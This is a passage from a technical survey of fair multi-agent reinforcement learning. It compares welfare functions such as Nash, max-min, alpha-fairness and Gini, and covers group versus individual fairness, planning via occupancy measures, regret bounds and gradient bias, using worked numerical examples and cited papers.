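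In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan try to settle how to rank policies fairly by using four axioms. The first three are efficiency, symmetry and a continuity condition. The fourth is that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's return under one policy to its return under the other. They prove that, if every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare meets all four axioms, apart from rescalings of the score that leave the ranking unchanged.

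The axiom about ratios does the most to exclude the alternatives. Under max-min, halving A's return and doubling B's is an improvement at (80, 1), because the minimum rises to 2, but makes no difference at (8, 4), because the minimum stays at 4. The axiom rules out treating the two cases differently, since the ratios are the same in both. Neither change affects Nash welfare. The axiom also makes the units of each agent's reward irrelevant. The proof still depends on a value judgement, because someone has a reason to reject the axiom if they think it more important to raise an agent from 1 to 2 when another has 80 than from 4 to 8 when another has 8.

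Mandal and Gan prove that maximizing Nash welfare gives every agent at least 1/N of what it would receive under max-min. When rewards can't be negative, Kelly's condition implies a stronger guarantee, that each agent gets at least 1/N of its own best possible return. Under this condition, no alternative policy has positive total percentage gains, so the ratios Vᵢ/Vᵢ* add up to at most N. No agent's return could therefore be more than N times higher under another policy. At the machine, A gets half of its best possible return of 40, and B gets half of its best of 10.

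*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of four plausible axioms also has a unique solution for two people, which gives both the same fraction of the most that each could get. At the original machine this is (20, 5), the same as Nash's solution. If B had only five steps' worth of work, however, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would move to about (26.7, 3.3), because B's best possible return would have halved. Nash's would remain at (20, 5), because the only options lost are ones that the two would not have chosen anyway. Both responses are defensible, and any proof that one is better would have to assume one of the disputed axioms.

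The designer must also choose whose returns to include. In the lending model of Wen and colleagues, where applicants' rewards come from loan offers, any efficient F that includes only the applicants' returns requires the bank to approve every application, however much it loses on defaults. To protect the bank, the designer has to treat it as another agent or set a minimum profit. Setting a minimum profit brings back the problem of choosing a limit.

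Siddique, Li and Cao train one network on many sets of generalized Gini weights, so that users can choose a policy that matches their preferences after training. Users can then compare outcomes instead of weights, but someone still has to choose when they disagree. The available policies also depend on the type of welfare function. In the shared-machine example, the best outcome under generalized Gini weights is (40, 0) or (8, 8), and a compromise such as (20, 5) ties for best only when the weights are exactly (0.8, 0.2).

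## Where the notions agree and where they conflict

The notions of fairness can conflict with only four agents and three policies. Agents 1 and 2 form one group, and agents 3 and 4 form another. The decision-maker must choose one of the policies P, Q and R and can't randomize between them.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | (10, 0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Group averages | 5 and 5 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
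| Total | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 144 | 16 |

P and R satisfy exact return parity, but Q doesn't. Q is the best policy under max-min and proportional fairness, while P has the highest total. Alpha-fairness with α = ½ still favours P, although agent 2 gets nothing under P. The standard Gini weights favour Q, but only by 3.25 to 3.125.

Every agent does better under Q than under R, but R satisfies parity and Q does not. If P were unavailable, tightening the tolerance from 1 to 0 would force the decision-maker to switch from Q to R, and all four agents would be worse off. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove a similar result for a standard type of classifier, in a model where a group benefits when more of its members get a positive decision. They show that as long as the parity constraint affects the outcome, some further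 tightening helps neither group and in some cases makes both worse off.

The table omits the merit rule of Jabbari and colleagues because checking it requires the probability of each action and the action's long-run value to the decision-maker, which the agents' returns alone don't provide. Suppose P, Q and R are three actions in a single decision. If the decision-maker earns the total of the agents' returns, always choosing Q breaks the rule because P is worth more. If the decision-maker's own profit is highest under Q, the same choice obeys the rule, even though the agents' returns are unchanged.

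### Inequality between groups and within them

A symmetric welfare function gives (6, 6, 2, 2) and (6, 2, 6, 2) the same score, because swapping the returns of agents 2 and 3 turns one into the other. This holds for every value of α and every choice of Gini weights. But if agents 1 and 2 form one group and agents 3 and 4 the other, the group averages are 6 and 2 in the first case and 4 and 4 in the second.

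Return parity has the opposite limitation, since it accepts P as readily as (5, 5, 5, 5).

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari et al., 2018) measures individual and group unfairness on one scale. The paper applies this scale to the benefits that people get from a classifier, but it works equally well for returns. One of its measures is half the average of (Vᵢ/μ)² − 1, where Vᵢ is agent i's return and μ is the mean return. This measure is the sum of a between-group part, calculated as if every agent received its group's average, and a within-group part. Suppose the first two of four agents form one group and the last two form another. Returns of (6, 6, 2, 2) and (6, 2, 6, 2) both have an overall inequality of 0.125, but it lies entirely between groups in the first case and entirely within them in the second.

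Policy P has an inequality of 0.25, all within groups, and Q has about 0.01, all between groups. If only inequality between groups is counted, Q is the most unequal of the three policies, although its overall inequality is about a twenty-fifth of P's.

Speicher and colleagues prove that such a conflict can arise whenever inequality divides into two parts like this. If the classifier with the least overall inequality doesn't also have the least inequality between groups, switching to one that does reduces the between-group part. Overall inequality can't fall because it was already at its minimum, so inequality within groups must rise. In tests on American income and reoffending data, they found that existing methods for group fairness may address only a small part of overall inequality and can increase inequality within groups.

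Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also criticise leading definitions of fairness for ignoring differences within groups. They add that these definitions legitimise inequality that is justified by merit. This second criticism applies to the merit rule, which lets the decision-maker at the shared machine give A all ten steps.

Dividing the population into smaller groups can turn inequality within groups into inequality between them. If each group has one agent, all inequality is between groups, and only R satisfies exact return parity. Eaton and colleagues prefer max-min fairness to equalising rewards because it avoids the losses that equalising can cause. If some policy gives every agent a return of 2, a max-min policy gives every agent at least 2.

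### From floors to welfare weights

Raising the minimum return for every agent as far as possible gives max-min fairness. In the four-agent example, the highest feasible minimum is 3, and only Q meets it.

Floors also correspond to weights on the agents' returns. At the shared machine, A earns 4 per step and B earns 1, and a decision-maker that maximises the total return must leave B at least 5. The result is (20, 5), the same as under proportional fairness. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the goal with a multiplier λ, so that the decision-maker maximises

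V_A + V_B + λ(V_B − 5).

B's return now has a weight of 1 + λ, so moving one step from B to A adds 4 to the weighted sum and subtracts 1 + λ. If λ is below 3, A gets every step and B falls short of the floor. If λ is above 3, B gets every step, which is more than the floor requires. The right multiplier is therefore 3, which raises B's weight from 1 to 4. It equals the amount by which the total falls when the floor rises by 1.

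Proportional fairness leads to the same ratio, since its weights at (20, 5) are 1/20 for A and 1/5 for B.

Return parity works similarly, but it lowers A's weight as well as raising B's. Allowing A at most 15 more than B also leads to (20, 5), with a multiplier of 0.6 and weights of 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. In the earlier case where B had only two steps' worth of work, exact parity reduces A's weight to zero, so the decision-maker gains nothing by raising A's return and leaves the machine idle. A floor can't have this effect because it only adds weight, and alpha-fairness can't because its weights are always positive.

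Whether the floor and proportional fairness agree depends on the numbers. If B earned 2 per step, a floor of 5 would give returns of (30, 5), and proportional fairness (20, 10).

### Why the weights do not settle the division

If A gets x of the ten steps, the weighted sum at the machine is

4x/20 + (10 − x)/5 = 2,

whatever x is. Every division is equally good under these weights, including (40, 0) and (0, 10). Floors of 2 and 8 also have a multiplier of 3, although they lead to (32, 2) and (8, 8).

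Proportional fairness selects a single division because its weights change with the returns. B's weight is 16 times A's at (32, 2) and equal to A's at (8, 8). It is four times A's only at (20, 5).

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed weights can fail in the same way in other constrained problems. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. If each region has a weight of 1, the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including one that stays in a single region forever. With any other fixed weights, the policy that solves the original problem isn't optimal.

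Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with the right multipliers, solutions to the constrained problem are always optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. They therefore keep changing the multipliers while the system runs, according to how far it is behind on each requirement. At the machine, this would make the decision-maker switch between A and B.

Hu and Chen work backwards from a classifier's decisions to the welfare weights that would make those decisions best. A person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person would gain from a little more of the resource. For a lender, the weights could show whose gains its decisions implicitly favour.

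The inference depends on diminishing returns, which Hu and Chen assume. At the machine, however, an extra step is always worth 4 to A and 1 to B, so (32, 2) and (8, 8) both imply that B's weight is four times A's. The implied weights are therefore a poor guide to how fairly the decision-maker treats B.

### When maximising welfare produces parity

A symmetric welfare function ignores group membership, but it can still favour a group whose members start worse off. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) asked when maximising alpha-fair welfare gives two groups equal selection rates. In their model, a decision-maker selects a fixed share of a population for a one-off benefit, such as a loan or a job interview. Members of a protected group have lower well-being than others if they aren't selected.

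The decision-maker chooses the people whose selection raises the welfare score most. Under proportional fairness, for example, raising someone from 1 to 1.6 counts for more than raising someone else from 2 to 2.8, because the first gain is 60% and the second is 40%. If the score were the plain sum, the second person would be chosen instead, because a gain of 0.8 is larger than a gain of 0.6.

In one scenario, selection is worth between 0.2 and 1 to members of the protected group and between 0.5 and 1.5 to everyone else. If the decision-maker selects 60% of the population, the two groups' selection rates are equal at an α of about 0.83, and raising α shifts selection towards the protected group. In most cases Chen and colleagues examine, parity corresponds to an α below 1, so proportional fairness (α = 1) selects a larger share of the protected group than of the others. A decision-maker who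 adopts parity to help that group may therefore help it less than proportional fairness would.

The pattern changes when selection can harm people, as when borrowers can't repay a mortgage and lose their homes. In a scenario where a third of the protected group would be worse off if selected, parity requires a higher α. If the decision-maker must select 80% of the population, no α produces parity, because selecting someone who would be harmed never increases alpha-fairness.

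Chen and colleagues also examine equality of opportunity, which concerns only qualified people. In their model, if there are as many places as qualified people, the decision-maker satisfies this rule only by selecting exactly those people, so the rule requires nothing beyond accuracy.

### Welfare functions that take account of groups

One way to combine the notions is to treat each group as an agent and apply a welfare function to the groups' average returns. In the four-agent example, max-min fairness between groups leads to P, where each group averages 5 and agent 2 gets nothing. Another way is to require exact return parity and apply max-min fairness between individuals. This leads to R, which gives every agent less than Q does.

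Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, propose a welfare function that covers both kinds of inequality but gives priority to inequality between groups. They designed it for incomes, and it can be applied to expected returns in two steps:

1. Reduce each group's returns to a single number with the power mean from alpha-fairness, using a parameter ω in place of α.
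2. Combine the groups' numbers with another power mean, using a parameter β that is at least as large as ω.

If β equals ω, group membership makes no difference. If ω is 0, only the groups' averages matter. When both parameters are 1, (6, 6, 2, 2) and (6, 2, 6, 2) each score about 3.46. Raising β to 2 lowers the first score to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The scores then differ because the function isn't symmetric between agents in different groups.

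Fleurbaey and colleagues keep some concern for inequality within groups because it may also be unfair. Two people of the same race and gender can differ in circumstances that they didn't choose and that nobody recorded.

However, giving more priority to differences between groups can favor a policy with less equal group averages. With both parameters at ½, P scores about 3.64 and Q about 3.48. Raising β to 2 lowers P's score to 3.33 and Q's only to 3.43, so Q becomes the better policy even though only P has equal group averages. Because agents 1 and 2 have such unequal returns under P, the first step reduces their group's value to 2.5, while the other group's value is 5. The second step then counts this difference as inequality between groups.

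### Conflicting measures and conflicting assumptions

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two conflict only when people apply the measures bluntly. Individual fairness here mainly means treating similar people similarly. In one example, an employer adjusts its hiring model so that more women get interviews, and a rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited. Binns thinks such disputes are usually about why the groups' records differ.

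Suppose a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Treating similar people similarly then also moves the college toward equal admission rates. If the college instead attributes the difference to personal choices, it can compare raw scores, and a suitable group measure would be equal calibration, which requires predictions of success to be equally reliable for both groups. In each case, the individual and group measures rest on the same assumption about why the scores differ.

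In 2022, Gajane and colleagues still listed the apparent conflict as an open challenge for fair reinforcement learning. They also report the objection that deciding which features make people similar already requires a moral judgement about fairness. This objection supports part of Binns's argument.

Binns's argument is convincing for disputes about who counts as similar, but it doesn't settle the choice between P and Q. Someone who believes that every difference in the four agents' returns is unjust must still decide whether a gap of 1 between the groups' averages is worse than leaving agent 2 with nothing.

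Repeated decisions also make it harder to say why people's records differ, because the decision-maker may have caused the difference. In the lending example, a bank that compares raw estimates of repayment would treat two otherwise identical applicants as different if it had once refused only one of them. To follow Binns's approach, the bank would have to correct for its past decisions by estimating what each applicant's record would have been without them.

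## How policies with fair returns are computed

After choosing a welfare function, a decision-maker must find the policy that maximises it. If the function is the plain sum of the agents' returns, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For most other welfare functions, the usual method for such problems fails and can produce a policy that is worse for every agent.

### Why working backwards fails

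The usual method, Bellman's recursion, starts at the last step and works backwards. For the sum of the agents' returns, Ju and colleagues write it as

Wₕ(s) = maxₐ [ Σᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Wₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where Wₕ(s) is the highest total that the agents can expect from state s at step h onwards. The decision-maker finds this number for every state at the last step, uses the results for the step before, and continues back to the start. It can treat each state separately because a better continuation from one state raises the expected total whatever happens in the others.

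A two-state example shows what changes when the welfare function is nonlinear. The process moves to state L or state R with equal probability, and the decision-maker then picks one of two options.

| State | One option (A, B) | Other option (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| L | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| R | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |

To maximise the sum, the decision-maker picks (4, 0) in L and (0, 4) in R, which gives a value vector of (2, 2). Planning from the start under max-min fairness leads to the same policy, because every other policy gives the worse-off agent less than 2.

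Now suppose the decision-maker applies max-min fairness separately in each state. In L, it picks (4, 0) with probability 0.2 and (0, 1) with probability 0.8, so each agent expects 0.8. In R, it does the reverse, and each agent again expects 0.8. The value vector is therefore (0.8, 0.8), which is 60% less than each agent could have had. Proportional fairness also loses value when applied state by state, but less. It gives (2, 2) if planned from the start and (1.25, 1.25) if applied state by state.

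The recursion fails because the right choice in L depends on the choice in R, and a single number assigned to L cannot represent that dependence. If the decision-maker picks (0, 4) in R, then choosing (4, 0) in L gives a minimum of 2, while (0, 1) gives a minimum of 0. If it picks (1, 0) in R, then (0, 1) is the better choice in L, with a minimum of 0.5 compared with 0 for (4, 0).

Applying max-min in each state doesn't protect anyone in individual runs either. Every option gives one agent nothing, so under both policies one agent ends each run with a return of 0.

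### Commitment and the starting state

To achieve (2, 2), the decision-maker must stick to its plan. Once chance has led to L, B gets nothing under the plan and has a reason to ask for max-min fairness from that point on. If the decision-maker grants this request, and A's matching request in R, both agents end up with only 0.8. An auditor who looked only at L would see the decision-maker give everything to A, because B would have been compensated in R, which didn't occur.

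In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) connect this problem to what decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency, where a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later. Their example uses generalized Gini welfare and contains no chance events, so the problem can arise without uncertainty.

*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy in a given state can depend on where the run began, if agents start with unequal rewards. Suppose that in some state the decision-maker gives a reward of 1 to either A or B at every step, and γ is 0.9. If the run starts in that state, the best fixed probabilities under max-min are 50% each. If the run starts one step earlier, with a reward of 3 to A, the best policy then serves A only a third of the time,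 which gives both agents a discounted return of 6. If B receives the 3 instead, the best policy serves A two thirds of the time.

The decision-maker must therefore choose when to start counting returns. If it plans afresh after the head start, it ignores A's advantage, and the returns are 7.5 and 4.5. If it keeps the original plan forever, it still favours B long after the head start has stopped mattering. Cousins and colleagues require a learner to find a nearly optimal policy from whatever state it is in, and let the user decide how long to follow that policy before planning again.

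The commitment problem disappears if returns are averages per step over an endless run and the decision-maker can always get back to every state that matters. A head start of 3 then has no effect on the average. Siddique and colleagues prove that in such processes a single fair policy is best from every starting state. Since learning is usually easier with discounting, they also bound the loss from using a policy that is optimal for discounted returns instead. A school admission or a medical treatment happens once, so averaging over an endless run makes little sense there and the commitment problem remains.

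### Choosing the whole policy at once

The alternative to Bellman's recursion is to choose the actions in all states together. Each agent's return is linear in the occupancy measure q, so Ju and colleagues solve

maximise F(Σ r₁q, …, Σ r_N q) over all valid q.

The sums run over all steps, states and actions, and the linear conditions given earlier define a valid q. Max-min, proportional fairness and alpha-fairness are all concave, which means the score of an average of two value vectors is at least the average of their scores. Because the scores are concave and the conditions are linear, a valid q that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard solvers can find it in polynomial time.

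In the L and R example, let x be the probability of reaching L and choosing (4, 0), and y the probability of reaching R and choosing (0, 4). Both lie between 0 and ½. The values are

V_A = 4x + (½ − y) and V_B = (½ − x) + 4y.

For max-min fairness, the decision-maker maximises a number v, subject to V_A ≥ v and V_B ≥ v. The solution is x = y = ½, with v = 2. Dividing x by the probability of reaching L gives 1, so the policy always chooses (4, 0) there.

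The solution is often a randomised policy. At the shared machine, max-min fairness gives each step to A with probability 0.2, and no single action repeated at every step would be fair. Siddique and colleagues prove that, with discounted returns, some randomised policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. Remembering the past can't help because a policy without memory can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy that uses the history. This holds only when F applies to expected returns. If the decision-maker instead applies F to the returns of each run, the best action can depend on the rewards so far, as Siddique and colleagues show in their 2026 work on inference-time alignment.

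Generalized Gini welfare takes more care, because the weights depend on who is worse off. It equals the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the agents. With ten agents there are 3,628,800 ways. Mandal and Gan, in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write one constraint for each, so their planning time grows faster than exponentially in the number of agents. When the environment is known, there is a shorter way. The sum of the k lowest returns is the largest value that

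kt − Σᵢ max(t − Vᵢ, 0)

takes over all numbers t, and Gini welfare is a weighted sum of these sums. Ten agents then require only about a hundred extra inequalities of each kind.

Planning for fairness in a known environment predates these methods. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang and Shah (2014) computed max-min policies with an added term that, according to Mandal and Gan, trades off the minimum return against the total. Zhang and Shah did not consider a decision-maker that has to learn how its environment works.

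### Learning an unknown environment

A learner that doesn't know the rewards or transitions has to learn them by trying actions. Letting each agent explore in its own interest isn't enough. Cousins and colleagues describe three options that give two agents rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (⅔, ⅔). The third is the best compromise but neither agent's favourite, so two learners that each served one agent would probably not try it often enough to discover its value.

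Ju and colleagues use optimism instead. Before each episode, their learner averages the rewards and transitions it has seen and puts a confidence interval around each average, which narrows as data accumulate. It then plans as if the true rewards and transitions were as favourable as those intervals allow. An action with little data therefore looks good, so the learner tries it and finds out whether it is.

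To be optimistic about rewards, the learner can add the margin of error to every agent's estimated reward, because no F considered here falls when an agent's return rises. Optimism about transitions is harder, because the transition probabilities become unknowns that multiply the unknown q, and the problem is no longer convex.

A larger table, z, solves this problem by listing the probability of each combination of state, action and next state. Suppose the data indicate that an action leads to L with probability 0.6, give or take 0.1, and the policy takes that action with probability 0.5. The entry for taking the action and arriving in L must then lie between 0.25 and 0.35. In general, each entry must lie between two fixed multiples of the sum of the entries for the same state and action, which is a linear condition. The learner solves the resulting convex program, follows the policy it gives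 for one episode, and updates its estimates.

The larger table limits the method to small problems. With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, q has 5,000 entries and z has 500,000. Ju and colleagues tested the algorithm only on randomly generated processes.

### What the regret bound depends on

Regret here is the total gap in welfare between the best fair policy and the policies the learner used. Over K episodes of H steps, with N agents, S states and A actions, Ju and colleagues prove that its main term is at most on the order of

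C_F · H²NS√(AK),

ignoring logarithms. The average gap per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The factor C_F reflects how sharply the welfare score can change when an agent's return changes. Under alpha-fairness, the slope at a return of V is V^(−α), which grows without bound as V approaches zero. Ju and colleagues assume a minimum reward of ε/H per step, which keeps every agent's return at ε or above. C_F is then ε^(−α) for alpha-fairness, 1/ε for proportional fairness and 1/N for max-min fairness.

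| Welfare function | C_F at ε = 0.1 | C_F at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-fairness, α = ½ | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| Proportional fairness, α = 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Max-min, two agents | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 2023 preprint and the published version, Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2024), *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent MDP Using Reinforcement Learning*, both state that C_F falls as α rises. According to their formula, this is true only if ε is above 1. When some agent may end up with very little, which is when fairness matters most, a higher α makes the guarantee much weaker.

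The shared machine example violates the assumption because an agent earns 0 while it waits. Adding 0.01 to both agents' rewards at every step would satisfy the assumption and barely change the fair division. Under proportional fairness, A's share would move from 5 steps to about 5.04. But ε would be only 0.1, which weakens the guarantee. A smaller addition would weaken it further, though it would also change the division less.

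Max-min fairness is the limit of alpha-fairness as α grows, but it needs no such minimum because its scores use a different scale. In the machine example, the best policy under α = 2 scores −0.225 and (20, 5) scores −0.25, a gap of 0.025. If both agents received equal returns, each would need 8.9 to match the first score and 8 to match the second, a gap of 0.9. Regret figures and values of C_F are therefore not comparable across different values of α.

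Changing the scale can remove the need for a minimum. Cousins and colleagues note that the power mean, which ranks policies in the same order as alpha-fairness, has a bounded slope when α is above 1. With two agents and α = 2, one more unit of return for either agent raises the power mean by at most 2, even when that agent has almost nothing. For α between 0 and 1, and for proportional fairness, the slope is still unbounded as an agent's return approaches zero.

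Cousins and colleagues' own learner, E4, works for any welfare function with a bounded slope. It extends E³, the algorithm behind Fair-E³, and at each step it either explores or proposes a policy that is nearly optimal from the current state. The bound on the number of exploratory steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, but halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about eight. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the exploratory steps could harm some groups unfairly.

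### Products, logarithms and slower rates

Mandal and Gan's regret bound for Nash welfare looks far worse than that of Ju and colleagues. They measure regret by the product of the n agents' returns and show that this regret is at most on the order of nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) over T episodes. They also prove that no learner can avoid regret on the order of n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT), which is exponential in the number of agents. For max-min fairness and generalized Gini welfare, their bound is H²S√(AT), which does not depend on the number of agents.

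Most of the exponential growth in regret comes from the scale of the product. If five agents each have a return of 10, the product is 100,000. Lowering one return to 9.9 reduces the product by 1,000 but the sum of logarithms by only 0.01. In the process that Mandal and Gan use for their lower bound, the best achievable product is close to (H/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of agents. As a fraction of that product, the unavoidable regret grows only in proportion to n, so their result doesn't show that fair policies become exponentially harder to learn as agents are added.

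Unlike the logarithm, the product stays finite when an agent gets nothing, so Mandal and Gan don't need a minimum return. However, their planning step is harder to carry out than Ju and colleagues' program because it has infinitely many variables rather than finitely many. They handle this by solving a related problem with finitely many variables.

Mandal and Gan also analyse a looser measure for max-min fairness, which compares the agents' totals over all episodes. A learner that serves only A in odd episodes and only B in even ones does badly in every episode but may do perfectly well on the totals. Their bound is lower by a factor of H under this measure, which suits agents who take part in every episode and care only about the sum.

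Some recent bounds for bandits are weaker. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) guarantees each agent a minimum reward and bounds the learner's fairness regret on the order of T^(3/4). Wang and Xu's *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) reaches the same rate for Nash welfare when agents share information only with their neighbours, compared with √T for a learner that aims only at efficiency. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000.

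Wang and Xu attribute the difference to fairness, but their evidence is too weak to show this. T^(3/4) is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better algorithm or proof might lower it. Mandal and Gan's learner achieves √T for Nash welfare with a central decision-maker, so fairness alone doesn't force the slower rate.

### Learning from records

A hospital or a bank may be unable to experiment on the people it serves and have only records of past decisions. Optimistic estimates would be dangerous here because the learner can't test them, so Ju and colleagues use pessimistic ones. They reduce each estimated reward by its margin of error plus H times the margin of error for the transition probabilities, because an error in those probabilities can affect every later step. They then solve the convex program with the reduced rewards and the estimated transition probabilities.

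The policy's shortfall from the best fair policy is at most 2N · C_F times the uncertainty that the best fair policy would encounter. The records therefore need to cover only the decisions a fair decision-maker would have made, not every possible action. Records from a bank that never lent to some group contain few such decisions.

Pessimism can also make the problem unsolvable. For example, an estimated reward in a 10-step episode might be 0.5, with a margin of 0.05. If the margins for the transitions add up to 0.01, the pessimistic reward is 0.5 − 0.05 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.35. If they add up to 0.06, it is −0.15. If an agent's return over the whole episode becomes negative, its logarithm is undefined, so proportional fairness can't rank the policies. Ju and colleagues assume that every agent's pessimistic return stays above ε, which is more likely with plenty of data.

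Pessimism also affects how returns are divided between agents. The learner subtracts the same margin from every agent's reward, which takes a larger share from those who earn little. Suppose the margins at the shared machine add up to 2 per run for each agent. Proportional fairness then gives A 4.25 steps instead of 5, and the actual returns are (17, 5.75). Optimism with the same margins would give A 5.75 steps. The learning method therefore changes how much priority the worse-off agent gets until the data are plentiful.

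### Following the gradient

When there are too many states to list, the usual approach is to represent the policy by a neural network with adjustable parameters θ and change them in the direction that raises the objective. This direction is the policy gradient. For proportional fairness, the chain rule gives

∇F = Σᵢ ∇Vᵢ / Vᵢ,

so the learner adds up the agents' separate gradients, each divided by that agent's return. Under alpha-fairness, the weight on agent i is Vᵢ^(−α).

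At (32, 2) in the machine example, an extra step for A is worth 4/32 = 0.125 and an extra step for B is worth 1/2 = 0.5, so the learner shifts time towards B. At (20, 5), both are worth 0.2 and it stops shifting time. In effect, the learner maximises a weighted sum of rewards, as in an ordinary problem, but recalculates the weights after every update because fixed weights would not determine how to divide time between A and B.

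The learner doesn't know the returns, so it estimates them from sample runs. The resulting estimate of the gradient is generally biased, although Ju and colleagues call it unbiased, because the average of 1/V isn't 1 divided by the average of V. Suppose an agent's return is 2 or 8 with equal probability. Its expected return is 5, so its weight, 1/V, should be 0.2. Estimates from single runs give weights of 0.5 or 0.125, which average about 0.31. With 100 runs per estimate, the average weight is about 0.201. Small samples give too much weight to agents whose returns vary a lot.

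*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) identifies this bias as the reason earlier guarantees required so much data. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) proved that a policy gradient method comes within a tolerance ξ of the best welfare after a number of runs proportional to 1/ξ⁴. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to 1/ξ², ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for a single reward. At a tolerance of 0.01, this lowers the number of runs from 100 million to 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

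The method gets the accuracy of a large sample with few runs on average. The learner draws a random number Q, which equals q with probability 2^(−q), and runs the policy 2^Q times. It starts with an estimate of the weight from one run, then adds 2^Q times the difference between the estimate from all the runs and the estimate from half of them. The factor 2^Q offsets the low probability of drawing a large sample, so on average the result equals the estimate from the largest sample allowed.

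Ganesh and Aggarwal show that ordinary averages reach the same rate for alpha-fairness if every return stays above some positive minimum, because the bias then shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. The weights still become extremely large when returns are close to zero. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* presents a related method in which several agents learn together, and adds a small constant to each value before computing its weight.

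### Deep learning with Gini weights

Ganesh and Aggarwal's guarantees require the weights to change gradually as returns change, so they do not cover max-min or generalized Gini welfare. A Gini weight jumps whenever two agents swap ranks. At the machine with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while B is behind, an extra step for A is worth 0.4 and one for B is worth 0.9. Once A falls behind, a step for A is worth 3.6 and one for B only 0.1. The learner therefore overshoots (8, 8) in one direction and then the other, and settles there only if its adjustments shrink over time.

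Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to Gini welfare in 2020. Two of them, A2C and PPO, are policy gradient methods that estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. With several agents, each action has a separate advantage for each agent, and the learner can combine these using weights based on the agents' current ranks.

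The third algorithm, DQN, fits the problem less well. It learns the long-run value of each action through Bellman's recursion and picks the action with the highest value, so it relies on the step that fails in the L and R example and normally doesn't randomise. Weng, who used a Gini version of DQN for the traffic lights, described it as only approximately maximising the welfare function. Ju and colleagues note that none of this work on deep Gini methods gives a bound on regret.

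## Fair on average, in each run, or at each moment

A value function averages an agent's return over random outcomes and adds up its rewards over time. Either step can hide unfair treatment. An agent with a good expected return may get nothing in half of all runs, and an agent with a good total may have waited years for its rewards.

### Three policies with the same value vector

At the shared machine, where A earns 4 per step and B earns 1, the decision-maker can give each agent five of the ten steps, toss a coin at every step, or toss one coin at the start and give the winner all ten. The value vector is (20, 5) under all three policies. The scores in the table use the geometric mean of the two returns, √(V_A · V_B), a version of Nash welfare. The welfare of expected returns is this formula applied to the returns averaged over runs, while expected welfare is the average of the formula's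 value in each run.

| Policy | Returns in a run | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps each | always (20, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| A coin toss at every step | usually close to (20, 5) | 10 | about 9.45 |
| One coin toss for the whole run | (40, 0) or (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |

With a toss at every step, A gets between four and six steps in about two thirds of runs, and one agent gets nothing in only one run out of 512. With a single toss, one agent gets nothing in every run.

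The two scores are equal if the welfare function is the plain sum, or if every run ends with the same returns. For any concave welfare function, expected welfare can't be higher than the welfare of expected returns, by Jensen's inequality. A high expected welfare therefore guarantees a high welfare of expected returns, but the single coin toss shows that the reverse is false.

### The case for scoring each run

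Fan and colleagues, in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose expected welfare so that a policy that is unfair in every run doesn't count as fair because the unfairness averages out. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both slightly less than 0.5. Expected Nash welfare is 0 for the first and almost 0.5 for the second.

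In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon describe a delivery company with two large clients. If the company picks one client at random at the start of each run and serves only that client, deliveries are equal on average. But the neglected client could end its contract before later runs even out the deliveries. Deschamps and colleagues recommend using expected returns when a policy will run many times, and scoring each run when every run has to turn out well.

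That advice depends on what counts as a run. Suppose the machine's ten steps are one working day, and the decision-maker tosses one coin every morning for 100 days. If each day is a run, expected welfare is 0. If all 100 days are one run, the agents' luck nearly evens out, and the expected geometric mean is about 9.95 per day, almost as high as for strict turn-taking. Someone who needs income every day will care about the result for single-day runs.

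### Averaging makes the scale matter

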